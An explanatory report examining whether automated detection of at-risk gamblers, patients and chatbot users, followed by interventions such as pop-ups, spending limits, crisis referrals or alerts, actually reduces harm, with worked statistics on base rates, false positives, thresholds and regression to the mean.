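# Does automated detection of at-risk users followed by intervention reduce harm?

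## What these systems do and what counts as reducing harm

Automated detection of at-risk users is the use of software to identify which users of a service may be in danger, so that the service can act before they come to harm. Gambling companies use it to find customers who may be losing control of their betting, health services to find patients who may attempt suicide, and chatbot companies to find users who write about harming themselves. The software estimates risk from the service's data and *flags* a person or conversation when the estimate passes a set level, the *threshold*. For example, a site might score its customers from 0 to 100 and flag everyone above a threshold of 80. The *intervention* is whatever the service does in response, such as a message, a spending limit, a phone call or an alert to a relative.

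### Three settings

Online gambling sites record every bet, deposit and login, and detection systems search these records for patterns associated with gambling problems. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) sorts the signals into five groups: how people bet, how they move money in and out, when and how often they play, whether they use the site's tools for limiting themselves, and profile details such as age. According to the trade outlet InGame, a commercial product from Mindway AI tracks a player over 92 days and produces a risk score, with 100 being the most worrying. In the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*, an employee of an operator with a rival product gave often cancelling withdrawals and often having insufficient funds as examples of what raises a score.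 A high score may lead someone to review the account.

Britain makes such monitoring a condition of an online gambling licence. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) lists seven kinds of indicator that operators must watch, including spending, time spent gambling and customer complaints. It ranks interventions by strength, from pop-ups and emails to phone calls, then spending limits that the customer must choose or the operator imposes, and finally closing the account. Operators must respond automatically to strong signs of harm, for example by blocking deposits immediately, and customers can contest these automatic decisions.

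In health care, these systems use medical records. The US Veterans Health Administration runs a programme called REACH VET. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it worked at the time. Each month, staff ran a statistical model on 61 items from each patient's record, including earlier suicide attempts and mental health diagnoses. The model listed the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator passed each name to a clinician, who checked the record for gaps in care and then contacted the patient to offer more help. Because the threshold was a fixed share of patients, the number flagged depended on how many patients a facility had and stayed much the same whether they were doing well or badly.

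Chatbots can judge a user's risk only from the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name someone the company may alert. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, with a target of under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. Most users will see a simpler response called a *crisis referral*, which is a message urging a person to contact a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. One example is ChatGPT's "Help is available" panel, which includes a helpline number.

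Companies choose where to set the threshold, and they revise it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier (the program that rates a message) underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting its thresholds in response.

### How good the flags are

Five terms describe how well flags match the users who are at risk. In an invented example, a service has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at risk. Its software flags 1,500 users, of whom 600 are at risk and 900 are not.

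| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all users who are in fact at risk | 1,000 of 10,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people at risk whom the system flags | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
| Specificity | Share of people not at risk whom the system leaves unflagged | 8,100 of 9,000, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are in fact at risk | 600 of 1,500, or 40% |
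| False positive | A flagged person who is not at risk | Any one of the 900 |

In most relevant settings, the base rate is far below 10%, so false positives are a much bigger problem than the table shows.

### The chain from flag to harm

A detection and intervention system spares someone harm only if six things are true in order: the person is at risk, the software flags them, the intervention reaches them, they take up what it offers, their behaviour changes, and they come to less harm as a result. Public health workers call a similar sequence a "care cascade", a term they first used for tuberculosis, HIV and other infections. In *Application of the Cascade of Care Framework to Guide Evidence-Informed Implementation*, Burchell, Grennan and colleagues (2026) describe counting how many people remain after each step, so that a clinic can see where it loses the most. Their hypothetical cancer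 screening programme loses 10% of people at most steps, and they warn that real losses may be substantially greater. Five successive losses of 10% leave 59 people out of 100.

Here is the chain for the 1,000 people at risk in the invented service. Each percentage is again made up and applies only to the people who got through the previous step.

| Link | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
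| At risk | | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 60% | 600 |
| Reached | 70% | 420 |
| Take up the offer | 30% | 126 |
| Change behaviour | 40% | 50 |
| Come to less harm | 50% | 25 |

No single figure in the middle column looks disastrous, yet the system helps only 25 people in 1,000, as the last row shows. A perfect detector, with a sensitivity of 100%, would raise that number to 42. Keeping the old detector but doubling the share of people who take up the offer would raise it to 50. A vendor's accuracy figure, even if reported honestly, is therefore a poor guide to benefit.

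Even 25 may overstate the number of people helped, because some of the 25 would have pulled back anyway. The intervention may also leave others worse off, including some of the 900 false positives, and the net count should subtract them.

People who are lost between being flagged and getting help are easy to overlook because, from the service's point of view, it has already acted. *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money* explains that the Dutch national lottery's tracking software writes a personal message when a player's behaviour triggers one, but the player has to go to a separate part of the site and click on the message to read it. Players who never go there are flagged but not reached. *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes*, on care after a suicide attempt, recommends that services count acceptance of a programme, referral, first contact and lasting engagement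 separately instead of combining them into one measure of success.

Some interventions, such as a spending limit imposed by a gambling site, don't need the user's consent, so no users are lost by declining them. The benefit may still be lost later through *displacement*, a shift of the risky behaviour to a place the system does not monitor. If a gambler hits the limit on one site and opens an account on another, the first site's records show a change in behaviour even though the gambler has only moved the betting elsewhere.

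The chain is also why researchers analyse a trial in two ways. Say a site picks 1,000 flagged customers at random to receive a phone call, and 400 of them answer. An *intention-to-treat analysis* compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not the intervention reached them, so it compares all 1,000 with the group that the site did not call. A *per-protocol analysis* includes only people who received what they were assigned, so it compares just the 400 with that group. People who answer may already be readier to change than people who don't, so a per-protocol analysis can make the call look more effective than it was.

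### Harm and its stand-ins

Harm here means the injury itself, such as debt, self-harm or death. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) lists job loss, family breakdown, imprisonment and suicide as harms of gambling. According to the paper, people who gamble heavily without meeting the criteria for a disorder are also harmed, usually less severely, but there are so many of them that they account for more of the total harm than people with a disorder do.

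A *proxy outcome* is something researchers measure in place of harm, such as the money a person stakes on one site or clicks on a helpline link. Researchers use proxies because they are cheap and quick to measure, and the company already has the data. But a change in the proxy may not bring a change in harm, so researchers have to check whether it does.

Gambling sites usually measure proxies for harm, commonly the amount a customer stakes or loses. Actual losses vary with luck, so many researchers prefer *theoretical loss*, which Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026), in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, define as the total bet multiplied by the house advantage. A player who stakes £2,000 in an evening on a game that keeps 4% on average has a theoretical loss of £80, whether she finishes £300 up or £500 down. Arshad and colleagues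 write that the field regards it as the most stable measure of how intensely someone gambles. However, *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* planned to use it as the main outcome but switched to net loss, which it found more stable in a sample where many people gambled little.

Either way, the measure is of gambling rather than harm, and the same loss can be trivial for one household and ruinous for another. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that operators mostly cannot see players' income or debts. They also describe problems with two other common proxies for harm, self-exclusion and questionnaires. Self-exclusion, where a player asks the site to ban them, is easy to record, but some players use it to prevent a problem they do not yet have, or just to close an account. Questionnaires such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index come closer to measuring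 harm, but people may answer them inaccurately, and the answers cover all of a person's gambling while the site's data cover only gambling on that site. Detectors are often trained on these same proxies, and a model trained on self-exclusions learns to predict self-exclusions. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 15 years of research on operators' data and found relatively few studies that checked players' risk status against the players' own reports.

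Britain's Gambling Commission similarly uses the "impact" of an intervention to mean a change in the customer's gambling activity. But it recommends, as good practice, that operators also follow up a sample of customers with problem-gambling questionnaires.

Health services are better placed to measure harm because they hold diagnoses and can look up deaths. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test a suicide-risk model in three US health systems. The main outcome is harm, measured as fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 or 180 days of a visit, using diagnosis codes and government death records. This still misses attempts that never come to a doctor's attention. Separate measures cover risk assessments, follow-up appointments and other services received. Stumbo and colleagues say the trial is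 needed because earlier work showed that the model was accurate but did not examine whether using it led to more care or fewer attempts.

Health services also track whether staff complete the steps of an intervention, which they can do without preventing any harm. According to GAO, the REACH VET dashboard tracked whether a coordinator had found a clinician for each flagged veteran, whether the clinician had reviewed the veteran's care and whether anyone had tried to contact the veteran.

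Chatbot companies see the least of what happens after they intervene. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* states that the company does not monitor or take part in conversations with helplines, which is right for privacy. The company's own data can therefore show that a referral appeared on the screen, and perhaps that the user clicked on it, but not whether anyone answered or whether the user was safe the next day. The usual measures for chatbots are therefore also proxies for reduced harm.

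### Why a fall after the flag proves little

The simplest way to judge one of these systems is to compare flagged people before and after the intervention, but they may improve even without help because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people picked at an extreme moment to be less extreme later. The Gambling Commission comes close to recommending this comparison in its guidance to operators: "Reduction of indicators of harm following action is the key measure."

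Imagine a site with 1,000 customers who all gamble in the same way. Each stakes £100 in an ordinary week and £500 in a heavy week, which comes at random one week in ten. The site flags everyone who stakes £500 and emails them a warning that nobody opens. In the first week it flags 100 people. The next week, 10 of them have another heavy week and the other 90 go back to £100, so their average stake is £140. Stakes among flagged customers have fallen by 72%, although the email had no effect. Over the same period, the average among the 900 unflagged customers has risen from £100 to £140, because 90 of them have had a heavy week. Total stakes on the site are £140,000 in both weeks.

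Real customers differ from one another, so real falls are less complete. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for measurements that follow a bell curve. The expected fall is C × σ × (1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary), C is how many standard deviations the flagged group's average lies above everyone's average, and ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements. If people never changed between periods, ρ would be 1 and there would be no fall. Linden simulated patients whose yearly costs averaged $5,000 with a standard deviation of $1,350, and picked out the costliest fifth, for whom C is about 1.4. Without treatment, their costs fell by $945 at a correlation of 0.5 and by about $1,418 at 0.25. He also gives figures for real patients with chronic illnesses who had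 not been in any programme for those illnesses. The costliest fifth averaged roughly $20,000 to $27,000 in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next.

Detection systems are especially exposed to this because they are designed to pick out people at an extreme. Suicidal crises also rise and fall, and someone who writes to a chatbot at their worst moment will often be somewhat better a week later, whatever the chatbot did. Comparing flagged people who get the intervention with equally flagged people who do not corrects for this. If the gambling site had sent its email to a random half of the 100, both halves would have dropped to about £140. If the emailed half had dropped to £130 instead, the email's effect would have been £10 per person, not the £370 suggested by a before-and-after comparison.

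## How many people are flagged wrongly, and where to set the threshold

A detector that classifies 99% of users correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because people who are not at risk usually far outnumber people who are. How many mistaken flags a service should accept in order to miss fewer people at risk depends on what it does to the people it flags.

### Calculating how many flags are right

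Among all users, the share who are at risk and get a flag is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who are not at risk but get one anyway is (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Positive predictive value is the first share divided by the two together:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

For the invented service with a base rate of 10%, this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

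Base rates are much lower for chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the IET, a British engineering institution, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used this estimate for its figure of "more than a million".

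Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 1.08 million of these people. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people, and only 12% of its flags are right. Raising specificity to 99.9% reduces the false positives to 0.8 million, and 57% of the flags are right. Raising sensitivity to 99% while specificity stays at 99% only increases the share of correct flags from 12% to 13%.

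The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. A detector with a specificity of 99.85% would flag that share of users even if nobody had written anything it was meant to detect. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly, and that its estimates "may change materially".

A detector that checks every message has a lower specificity per person than per message, because each message is another chance for a false flag. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99%, and a user sends 100 harmless messages a week. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag that week, so the weekly specificity per user is about 99%.

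### Stated intent and future attempts

In the ChatGPT example, a flag is correct if the user has written about planning or intending suicide, which a clinician can check by reading the conversation. Its correctness doesn't depend on whether the user later attempts suicide, which no one can check at the time.

Suicide attempts are much rarer than statements of suicidal intent. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses a US rate of 175 attempts per 100,000 people a year, based on hospital and emergency department data. That is about 0.003% of people in a week, while the share of ChatGPT users who state intent in a week is about 45 times higher. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of Americans and many attempts never reach a hospital, but the gap is wide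 enough to suggest that most people who state intent in a given week do not attempt suicide that week. Other people attempt suicide without having told a chatbot anything. A detector that recognises stated intent very well can therefore still predict attempts poorly.

### How well detectors recognise stated intent

Developers often test these detectors on artificial messages. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from the health technology company Verily, where most of them work. They used 1,800 messages generated by language models, half of them describing a crisis such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. The filter correctly flagged 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. These messages were probably easier to classify than real ones. Of the crisis messages, 91% stated the risk directly,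 and the harmless messages dealt with matters such as appointments and insurance. The two clinicians who labelled the messages hardly ever disagreed.

On 794 messages from an outside dataset, the filter's sensitivity was still 98.2%, but its specificity fell to 85.9%. Nelson and colleagues use the filter's accuracy on their own messages to calculate that 72% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 2%. With its accuracy on the outside messages, the same formula gives 12%.

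They also tested a general moderation filter from OpenAI. On the artificial messages, it caught only 42% of crises, partly because it was not built to cover all the same categories, but its specificity was 99.9%. On the outside messages, it caught 88% of crises with a specificity of 90%. A buyer's impression of the filter would therefore depend heavily on which test they saw.

Real conversations are a better test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, a base rate of 1%. The language model that the team used as a judge had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its flags were right. With the same accuracy at ChatGPT's base rate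 of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%.

Judging how serious a statement is seems harder than noticing it. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports F1 scores for language models and moderation filters that sorted texts into four levels of suicide risk. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. Every system did worst on suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide without action), with scores from 0.15 to 0.32, although only 54 texts belonged to this level. The moderation filters scored above 0.7 on actual attempts, but they put too many other texts in that category. A service that reserves its strongest intervention for the most serious level would therefore use it on some people who belong in a lower one.

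### How well detectors recognise problem gambling

Researchers have checked some gambling models against what players say about themselves. In France, the online gambling regulator recruited 9,306 players from all licensed sites. Researchers combined their answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index with a year of their betting records and trained models to identify high scorers. The models had an AUC of 83% for players who scored 5 or more (moderate-to-high risk) and 88% for those who scored 8 or more (high risk).

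AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the problem than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends on neither a threshold nor a base rate, so it doesn't show how many flags would be right. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and 5% of a site's customers have a serious problem. With an AUC of 88% and a threshold that gives a specificity of 90%, the model would catch 64% of the customers with a serious problem, and only a quarter of its flags would be right.

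The questionnaire covers the past year, including whether people bet more than they could afford to lose. A match with it shows that betting records contain information about problems players already report, but not that a model can predict a problem before it develops. A high score is also not a diagnosis, and players who agree to answer a survey may differ from those who don't.

Some models have not had even this check. *A Machine Learning Approach to Social Work Intervention* (Nower, Stanmyre and Leibowitz, 2026) used software to sort 128,547 online gamblers in a US state into three groups by betting pattern, and called one of them high-risk. It reports a silhouette score of 0.86, which measures how distinct the groups are from one another and is easy to mistake for an AUC. The study had no questionnaire or later outcome to show whether people in the high-risk group were coming to harm.

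### How well models predict suicide

False positives have been a problem in suicide prediction for decades. In a 1983 study, the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny tried to predict which patients would die by suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of the patients he classed as high-risk did not die by suicide, while most of the patients who did were ones he had classed as low-risk.

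Models trained on medical records rank patients well but still flag many people wrongly. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of about 85% for suicide attempts after visits to mental health specialists. Of patients scoring in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviews 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy, but most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for deaths.

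*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 newer studies. Pooled AUC ranged from 69% to 93%, sensitivity from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. The highest AUC and sensitivity came from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who harmed themselves and people who did not. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, pooled sensitivity was only 45% to 46%. Spittal and colleagues judged three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

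Case-control studies also inflate positive predictive value, because the researchers choose the base rate. For example, the review includes a 2023 study by Edgcomb and colleagues of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. In that sample, 90% of flags were right. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, about 18% of flags would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity.

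Spittal and colleagues compare populations using the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). This is how many times more likely a person at risk is to be flagged than a person not at risk. Multiplying the odds that a person is at risk before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. The table shows the results that a ratio of 10 would give.

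| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the last rows may be too favourable, because hospital staff mostly want to know who is at risk in the next few days or weeks. In the four weeks after people leave a psychiatric hospital, the base rate of self-harm is 2.1% instead of 6.5%. At that rate, only 30% of flags would be correct with a ratio of 20, which is twice what current models achieve.

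### The break-even rule

Whether 12% or 57% is good enough depends on the intervention. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *b* the benefit of intervening if the person is at risk, and *c* the cost to the person if they are not. On average, intervening does *p* × *b* of good and (1 − *p*) × *c* of harm. It is worth doing when the good is greater:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

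A banner with a helpline number briefly irritates someone who doesn't need it. If the average benefit to someone at risk is 1,000 times as large as that irritation, showing the banner does more good than harm as long as more than 1 in 1,001 of the people flagged (about 0.1%) are at risk. A detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is easily accurate enough.

A police visit can frighten or humiliate someone who was never in danger, and in the worst case injure them. Suppose it does half as much harm to that person as it does good to someone at risk. Visits then do more good than harm only if more than 33% (0.5/1.5) of the people flagged are at risk. A detector whose flags are correct 57% of the time meets that threshold, but one whose flags are correct 12% of the time does not. The ratio of one half is invented, and someone who thinks the harm equals the benefit would set the threshold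 at 50%.

The benefit *b* is an average over everyone at risk, including people who ignore the intervention and people it makes worse. If nobody reads the banner, *b* is zero and there is no reason to show it. If police visits harm people in crisis more than they help, *b* is negative and even a perfect detector would not justify them. Estimating *b* requires testing the intervention, because accuracy studies don't measure it.

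A service also spends time and money on each flagged person, whether or not the flag is right. If this spending is *k* per person, in the same units as *b* and *c*, the break-even point rises to (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*). At ChatGPT's scale, the detector whose flags are right 12% of the time would raise about 9 million flags a week. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless consider human review essential, because even the best filters raise so many false alarms. Some services set the threshold by how many people they can handle, as the US veterans' programme does by flagging a fixed share of patients.

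### Moving the threshold

If a service raises the threshold, a larger share of its flags will be correct, but it will miss more at-risk people. The next table shows the effect of changing only the threshold, starting from the detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. As before, the figures are based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right | People at risk missed per week | Chance that someone exactly at the threshold is at risk |
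|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.5% | 95% | 3% | 30,000 | 0.08% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 12% | 120,000 | 1% |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 51% | 360,000 | 13% |

Raising this detector's specificity to 99.9% lowers its sensitivity to 70%. The earlier example, in which 57% of flags were right, had 90% sensitivity at the same specificity. Achieving both would require a better detector.

The last column is the best guide for choosing a threshold, because moving the threshold only affects people close to it, while positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged, including people with very high scores. At the high threshold, 51% of flags are right, but people who only just reach it have a 13% chance of being at risk. That is below the 33% needed for a police visit, so on these assumptions visiting them does more harm than good. The threshold would have to rise until about 73% of all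 flags were right, and the detector would then miss 42% of the people at risk. The low threshold is also slightly too low for the banner, because people who only just reach it have a 0.08% chance of being at risk and the banner needs 0.1%.

One detector can therefore have several thresholds, showing a banner at a low one and intervening more forcefully at higher ones. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people with an estimated risk of 10% are at risk.

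### How accurate a suicide model has to be

Ross and colleagues did a similar calculation for US primary care, with money as the main cost. They simulated a population of adults in which a model flags patients each year and a doctor assesses everyone flagged, for $76 each. The patients then receive one of two interventions. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 and reduces suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, costs $1,088 and reduces attempts by 53%. Both effects come from meta-analyses of randomised trials. Ross and colleagues counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health.

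At a specificity of 95%, the phone calls were cost-effective if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%, and the therapy if it was at least 36%. Three existing suicide models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at that specificity, so all three met the threshold for the calls and one met it for the therapy. The share of flagged patients who would attempt suicide within the year had to be only about 0.8% for the calls and 1.7% for the therapy. Ross and colleagues note that US guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients with a similar yearly risk of stroke, between 0.6% and 2%.

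The required accuracy depends on the assumptions. If the interventions worked half as well, the required shares would double to 1.6% and 3.4%. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per life-year, the calls would need a sensitivity of 57%. Ross and colleagues also assumed that 99% of patients would accept the calls and 90% the therapy, based on trials with military personnel who had recently been suicidal or attempted suicide. The assumed benefits came from trials that mostly involved people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Someone who gets an unexpected call because of a computer score may respond differently. For this reason, Ross and colleagues supported pilot projects but thought it was too early to use their results to justify large-scale adoption.

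They also left out harms to people flagged wrongly, such as stigma, because they had no data on these from primary care. Their *c* is therefore only the patient's time, which they count only in their broader analysis of costs to society. This is roughly two hours for the assessment and phone calls, or 25 hours for the assessment and therapy. With a sensitivity of 25%, the model would flag about 5,000 of every 100,000 patients a year, and the phone calls would prevent about six attempts. A small harm to each person flagged could therefore cancel out much of the benefit.

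Spittal and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar accuracy figures. They think the models are not good enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They accept that Ross and colleagues' programmes might be cost-effective, but object that if a model's sensitivity is below 50%, most of the people who will harm themselves won't get the intervention. They would rather offer a proper assessment and effective aftercare to everyone a hospital treats for self-harm. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* responds to such criticism by arguing that low positive predictive values are unavoidable for rare outcomes. It cites an English analysis in which a tool for people with severe mental illness saved money and slightly improved health when services acted on a suicide risk of 1%.

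Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different patients in mind. Of people treated in hospital for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year. At the accuracy Spittal and colleagues found, patients whom a model doesn't flag still have a risk of about 10%. If aftercare is worthwhile at a risk of 1% or 2%, it is worthwhile for all of these patients, flagged or not, so the model doesn't help decide who should get it. In primary care, where the average yearly risk of an attempt is around 0.2%, a service cannot offer therapy to everyone, so even a weak model could help staff choose whom to offer it to.

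### People the system misses

People who are not flagged can still be in danger. In Simon and colleagues' study, 57% of suicide attempts after specialist visits came from outside the top 5% of scores. Spittal and colleagues worry that a low score can falsely reassure staff, who may then neglect basic care.

Missed cases are harder to count than false positives because someone has to search the unflagged conversations. In 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm but had not triggered the product's safety classifier. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code.

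Outsiders can look for missed cases by posing as users. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media on teenage accounts linked to a parent's. A tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote for 15 minutes about harming herself, and others continued for up to an hour, without any alert to the parent. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the group's findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the alert and prompt counts alone, because many prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not call for an alert. Testers also can't tell whether the software failed to recognise the danger or recognised it but stayed below the threshold for telling a parent. If the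 accounts were linked correctly, the long conversations without an alert are still serious failures.

### Unequal errors between groups

A model can be accurate overall but perform poorly for some groups. A study by Coley and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), suggests that suicide prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaskan Native patients. One likely reason is that these models are trained on health records, which contain less information about people who have trouble getting care.

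The review by Spittal and colleagues includes an extreme case, a 2024 study by Haroz and colleagues of 16,835 patients in an American Indian health service. The model flagged 37% of the patients who later harmed themselves, but also 28% of those who did not. Within 90 days, 2.5% of flagged patients harmed themselves, compared with 1.9% of all patients, so clinicians learned almost nothing from a flag.

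Even if a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, its flags are less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. Suppose sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99% in both groups, and the base rates are 1% and 0.2%. Then 48% of flags are right in the first group, but only 15% in the second. If intervening does more good than harm only when over 33% of flags are right, acting on every flag would be harmful overall in the second group but not the first. A service can detect this difference only if it measures base rates and errors separately for each group.

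## Messages, limits and forced breaks on gambling sites

When a detector flags a customer, a gambling site can automatically show a message, suggest a spending limit, cap losses or temporarily lock the account. Even a weak detector is accurate enough to trigger a harmless message that is easy to send, so the main question is whether the message helps. Most trials so far have measured betting rather than harm, and most tested these tools on ordinary customers or volunteers instead of people a detector had flagged.

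### Pop-ups during play

A pop-up interrupts a game with a message, typically after a set amount of play. This is a crude way to detect at-risk users, since it flags anyone who plays for a long time without stopping. Auer and Griffiths (2016), in *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, summarise two earlier studies of a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 online slot games in a row, or nearly an hour and a half of play at five seconds a game. In about 10,000 sessions, five players stopped at that point before the site introduced the message and 45 did afterwards, still less than 1%.

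The site then rewrote the message to include a comparison with other players and encourage players to reflect on their own play. In samples of 800,000 sessions for each version, 1.39% of players who saw the new message stopped, compared with 0.67% for the old one, a difference of about seven in every thousand. Neither study shows whether the players who stopped came back soon afterwards.

Pop-ups have done better in laboratories. *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) reports that, in an experiment with 72 people playing a slot machine, a pop-up reminder helped players keep to a spending limit they had chosen beforehand. But people in a laboratory know researchers are watching and have less reason to dismiss a message.

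### Personalised feedback on spending

Gambling sites can give customers feedback on how much they have lost, since some may not know. Auer and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which people who had underestimated their losses over three months bet and lost less in the three months after getting this feedback.

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, tested giving customers feedback on their losses in 2015. Auer and Griffiths randomly drew 17,452 customers who had lost money in the past month, oversampling heavy gamblers, and divided them into six groups. Four groups saw how much they had lost in the last month and a chart of their losses over six months. Some of these customers also saw the average customer's loss, about 400 kroner a month, or a recommendation to use tools such as spending limits. The fifth group saw only the recommendation, and the sixth saw nothing.

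The median customer's theoretical loss was 42% lower in the week after reading a message than in the week before. In the control group, which saw no message, it was 36% lower, so most of the fall was not due to the messages. Part of the fall comes from how Auer and Griffiths measured change. They divided each customer's change by the amount for the first week, which is impossible for someone who gambled nothing that week. A customer who gambled nothing in the second week counted as a fall of 100%. This makes people who gamble irregularly seem to cut down even if their habits stay the same.

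That leaves a difference of six percentage points. Random assignment should have made even this small gap trustworthy, but the per-protocol analysis lost most of that advantage by comparing volunteers with a whole control group. Customers in the message groups had to click to take part, and only 5,528 did. The control group had nothing to click, so Auer and Griffiths included all its members and treated every day they gambled as if it were the day of a message. This seems to count a daily gambler up to 30 times in the control figure but only once in the message figure. The types of customer who gambled most often also showed smaller falls, so the uneven counting could explain some or all of the gap.

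Any effect of the messages was probably short-lived. Over 30 days, the amount wagered tended to go up in all the message groups. Telling people what the average customer lost made no significant difference.

The study also sorted customers into five types. Among 1,010 at-risk casino players, 62% of whom had previously excluded themselves from gambling, gambling fell by a median of 16% with feedback alone and 35% with the recommendation alone. Sports bettors who received all three kinds of message increased their gambling by 18%. An algorithm chose the types so that their responses to the messages would differ as much as possible, which probably exaggerates such contrasts. Auer worked for neccton, a vendor of player-tracking software.

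Some sites show players a risk rating as well as their spending, which comes closer to a full detection system. The tracking tool PlayScan rates players green, yellow or red. Auer and Griffiths describe a study of 779 customers of the Swedish operator Svenska Spel, in which yellow players who used PlayScan deposited and gambled less than those who did not. The difference remained 24 weeks later, but the PlayScan users had chosen to enrol and may already have wanted to cut down. In a separate study of 9,528 PlayScan users, many people tried the tool at first but few kept using it.

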